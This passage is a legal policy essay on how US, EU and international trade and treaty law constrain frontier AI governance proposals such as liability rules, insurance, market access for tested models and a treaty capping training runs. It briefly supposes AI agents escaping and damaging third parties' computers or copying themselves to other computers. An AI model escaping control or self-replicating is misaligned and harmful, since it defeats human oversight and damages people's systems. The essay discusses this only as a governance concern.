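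Anthropic's June framework would have best protected the right to sue, because it recommended preserving claims under state law and giving developers no immunity for complying with federal rules. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the leaked bill represented the framework's proposals. But Hashim reports that the bill was written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A victim might still have won damages after being harmed, but a state judge could not have stopped the model beforehand on that ground. Anthropic has since called the bill's wording "not precise enough".

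Congress seems to be moving away from overriding state law. Hashim and colleagues report that the December versions of the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would all leave stronger state laws in place. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would allow a narrow override in return for a strong federal law. That trade would be reasonable if the override covered duplicate reporting rules. It would be harder to defend if the override covered damages claims, because they cost a careful developer little and are the only way most victims get compensated.

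The July bill also made licensed evaluators immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. Victims would have had to prove this with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Some protection makes sense, because few evaluators could insure against an epidemic. But an evaluator who was merely careless would owe nothing, and if the developer went bankrupt, the victims would have nobody left to sue.

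### A new liability or insurance rule

The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would probably help someone whose computer was damaged by an escaped agent, because the owner otherwise has to prove carelessness. Congress could also require developers to carry insurance, as it does for nuclear reactors. Little in existing American law would prevent these measures, though a rule that applied to past releases could face a constitutional challenge.

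EU member states have much less freedom to set their own product liability rules. Article 3 of the Product Liability Directive bars them from adopting stricter or weaker rules than the Directive's unless it allows them to. France broke the same principle under the old directive by making shops and other suppliers as liable as manufacturers, and the Court of Justice ruled against it in 2002. By 2006 France had still not fully complied, so the Court ordered it to pay €31,650 a day until it did.

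If France now made developers pay for every injury a chatbot caused, defective or not, it would probably lose again. It has several other options:

1. **Cover losses outside the Directive.** In a 2009 case about an alternator that had caught fire at a hospital in Lyon, the Court let countries impose strict liability for damage to property used for work. France could therefore protect the factory owner whose control system an intruder wrecks with a model's help.
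2. **Base liability on something other than a defect.** The Directive leaves national negligence law alone, so France could define more precisely what a careful developer has to do. Developers would challenge a rule that looked like product liability under another name.
3. **Persuade the EU to change its own law.** The members of the European Parliament who want to revive the AI Liability Directive are trying to do this.

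The Directive does not prevent member states from making insurance compulsory, but the AI Act might. Under its recitals, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act authorises them to. A developer could argue that a French law barring uninsured AI systems from sale is such a restriction. An EU-wide insurance rule would avoid the dispute.

### Market access for tested models

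Amodei also proposes a coalition of democracies that would adopt compatible safety standards, share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. He wants to make staying outside it less and less attractive. Members could do that by admitting only models that had passed the coalition's tests.

Apart from the source-code clauses, the main obstacle is most-favoured-nation treatment, a central rule of world trade law. A WTO member that gives one country's goods or services an advantage must generally give it to every other member's. Belgium once imposed a charge on imports bought by public bodies but exempted goods from countries whose family allowances resembled its own. In 1952 a panel found the exemption inconsistent with the rule because it depended on the exporting country's policies. If Canada admitted a British model because Britain belonged to the coalition but excluded an identical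 Brazilian one, Brazil would have a strong case.

A dispute about shrimp suggests how to redesign the plan. The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets. It lost the dispute in 1998, partly because it required exporters to adopt nearly the same programme as its own and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. It then accepted other programmes that worked equally well and offered to negotiate with the remaining exporters. The Appellate Body upheld the revised ban in 2001.

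Canada should therefore test the model regardless of its country of origin. A Brazilian developer could take the coalition's test or show that a Brazilian test was just as good. The coalition could still recognise its members' test results if other countries had a fair chance to earn the same recognition. Amodei would also require members not to use AI for repression. Excluding a safe model because its home government failed that condition would be harder to defend, because the condition does not concern the product's safety. Canada would have to rely on an exception for public morals or security.

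### A treaty that limits development

In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction risk, published a draft treaty that would cap the size of training runs and put large groups of AI chips under international monitoring. No existing law prevents governments from agreeing to such a treaty. The difficulties are that some countries may not join and that legislatures may later change their minds.

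Suppose the United States, China and Canada sign a treaty that bars exports of AI chips to countries outside it and gives inspectors access to model weights. Japan and Mexico do not join. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the usual rules for resolving conflicts between a new treaty and older agreements. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary international law.

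Article 30 deals with successive treaties on the same subject. If two countries have joined both treaties, the later one generally prevails between them. If one of them has joined only the older treaty, the older one still applies. Japan would therefore keep its WTO rights against all three signatories and could complain about the chip ban.

Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets some parties to a treaty change it among themselves, as long as the treaty does not forbid this and the change leaves the other parties' rights and the treaty's purpose intact. If model weights counted as source code, Canada and the United States could probably set aside the USMCA's source-code clause between themselves, but not for a Mexican developer. Changing WTO rules this way is more doubtful. In 2015 the Appellate Body rejected Peru's argument that a trade deal with Guatemala had altered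 their WTO obligations, because the WTO has its own procedures for such changes.

One of those procedures is a waiver. The WTO granted one in 2003 to a group of countries that had agreed to trade rough diamonds only with one another, to keep rebel armies from using diamonds to finance wars. A waiver for AI chips would need broad support, including from many countries the ban would hurt.

Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's Charter obligations prevail over its obligations under any other treaty. Those Charter obligations include obeying binding decisions of the Security Council. In 1992 Libya relied on an aviation treaty to resist handing over two men accused of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, but the International Court of Justice found, at a preliminary stage, that a Security Council resolution prevailed over the treaty. An AI treaty would have this priority only if the Council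 ordered states to comply with it, and any of the five permanent members could veto that order.

#### Keeping the promise in the United States

The American president can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. Many treaties also have no direct effect in American courts until Congress passes a law implementing them. Inspectors would need such a law to enter a private data centre, and the law would have to respect the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. Congress could model it on the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for a warrant when the owner of a plant refuses entry.

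A later Congress could undo all of this with an ordinary statute. When a treaty and a statute conflict, American courts apply the newer one. Even a Security Council decision doesn't prevent this. In 1971 Congress allowed imports of chrome from Rhodesia despite UN sanctions, and a federal appeals court upheld its power to do so. The imports were legal under American law even though they put the United States in breach of international law. Other countries would therefore be wise to insist on monitoring that gives early warning of a withdrawal.

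#### Starting with a framework, or with the models

Governments could begin with a framework convention, which sets out general duties and leaves binding limits to later agreements called protocols. The ozone convention of 1985 led to limits on ozone-damaging chemicals within two years. The climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it. Governments agreed on ozone limits faster partly because only a few companies made the chemicals and they expected to have substitutes soon. Frontier AI also has few producers, but they have no substitute to switch to.

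The Council of Europe adopted a framework convention on AI in 2024. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, and it sets no limit on AI development. A protocol on training runs would need almost entirely new terms.

The legal researchers Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi have proposed treaty-following AI. Governments would agree on a treaty for AI agents to obey, and developers would build agents that refuse to break it. If the agents worked as intended, a government could not easily use them to hide an oversized training run. Inspectors would still have to confirm that each country ran the agreed agents, and somebody would have to settle what the treaty meant when an agent's interpretation differed from a government's. Current training methods cannot guarantee that an agent will always follow a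 rule, so treaty-following AI is better as an addition to inspection than as a replacement.

### What survives

| Proposal | Main obstacle | Main support | Version that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Private, verified slowdown** | US and EU competition law | The right to lobby together | A limit that a public authority sets |
| **Testing with power to block** | Constitutional limits on presidents and private evaluators | Approval of drugs and aircraft | A statute under which officials or judges decide, and damages claims continue |
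| **Liability or insurance** | EU ban on stricter national rules | US nuclear insurance | A federal statute in the US; an EU-wide rule, or national rules for losses outside the Directive |
| **Market access for tested models** | Most-favoured-nation treatment; source-code clauses | Each country's right to choose its level of safety | A test open to models from every country |
| **Treaty with inspection** | Outsiders' trade rights; later US statutes | Arms control inspections | A treaty with a trade waiver, national laws and early warning of withdrawal |

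How firmly existing law blocks a governance proposal depends on who would enact it. An ordinary majority in Congress cannot remove constitutional rights, and treaty members cannot cancel the rights of countries that have not joined. The French parliament cannot override the Product Liability Directive, but the EU's legislature can amend it. Congress can likewise change the Sherman Act or decide how far federal law overrides state law.

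Other rules mainly make a proposal more expensive or slower to carry out. Canada can keep an unlawful trade rule if it accepts retaliation. A government can halt a data centre and compensate the owner. Warrants and court hearings delay an inspector, perhaps by days. That delay matters a great deal if a model is copying itself to other computers, but very little if the dispute is about next year's training run.

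### Is existing law an excuse for doing nothing?

The accusation is partly true. Antitrust law does not prevent a company from slowing down alone, and Congress could lift the antitrust obstacle to a joint slowdown. The main objections in Washington have not been legal. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). These objections would remain even without the Sherman Act, as would the need for 60 Senate votes to pass most bills.

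The defence of the older rules is that each guards against a familiar abuse. For example, the government accused the carmakers of delaying smog controls, and an American ban hit Indonesia's clove cigarettes but spared menthols. Overreach is also a current worry. Hashim, a critic of Anthropic's draft, attributes the draft's weakness partly to the company having been targeted by "a capricious executive branch".

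The risks of collusion, discrimination against foreigners and misuse of emergency powers are reasons to redesign a proposal rather than abandon it. A limit set by a regulator gives developers less room to collude than one they negotiate in private. A test open to every country is hard to use against foreigners alone. An emergency order that expires after 45 days limits how long an official can punish a company without new evidence.

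The accusation is strongest in an emergency. If three developers discovered on a Friday evening that their models could all help someone release a pathogen, each could withdraw its own model immediately. But if each were willing to do so only if the others did too, no American statute now in force would clearly protect an agreement made that night to withdraw them together.
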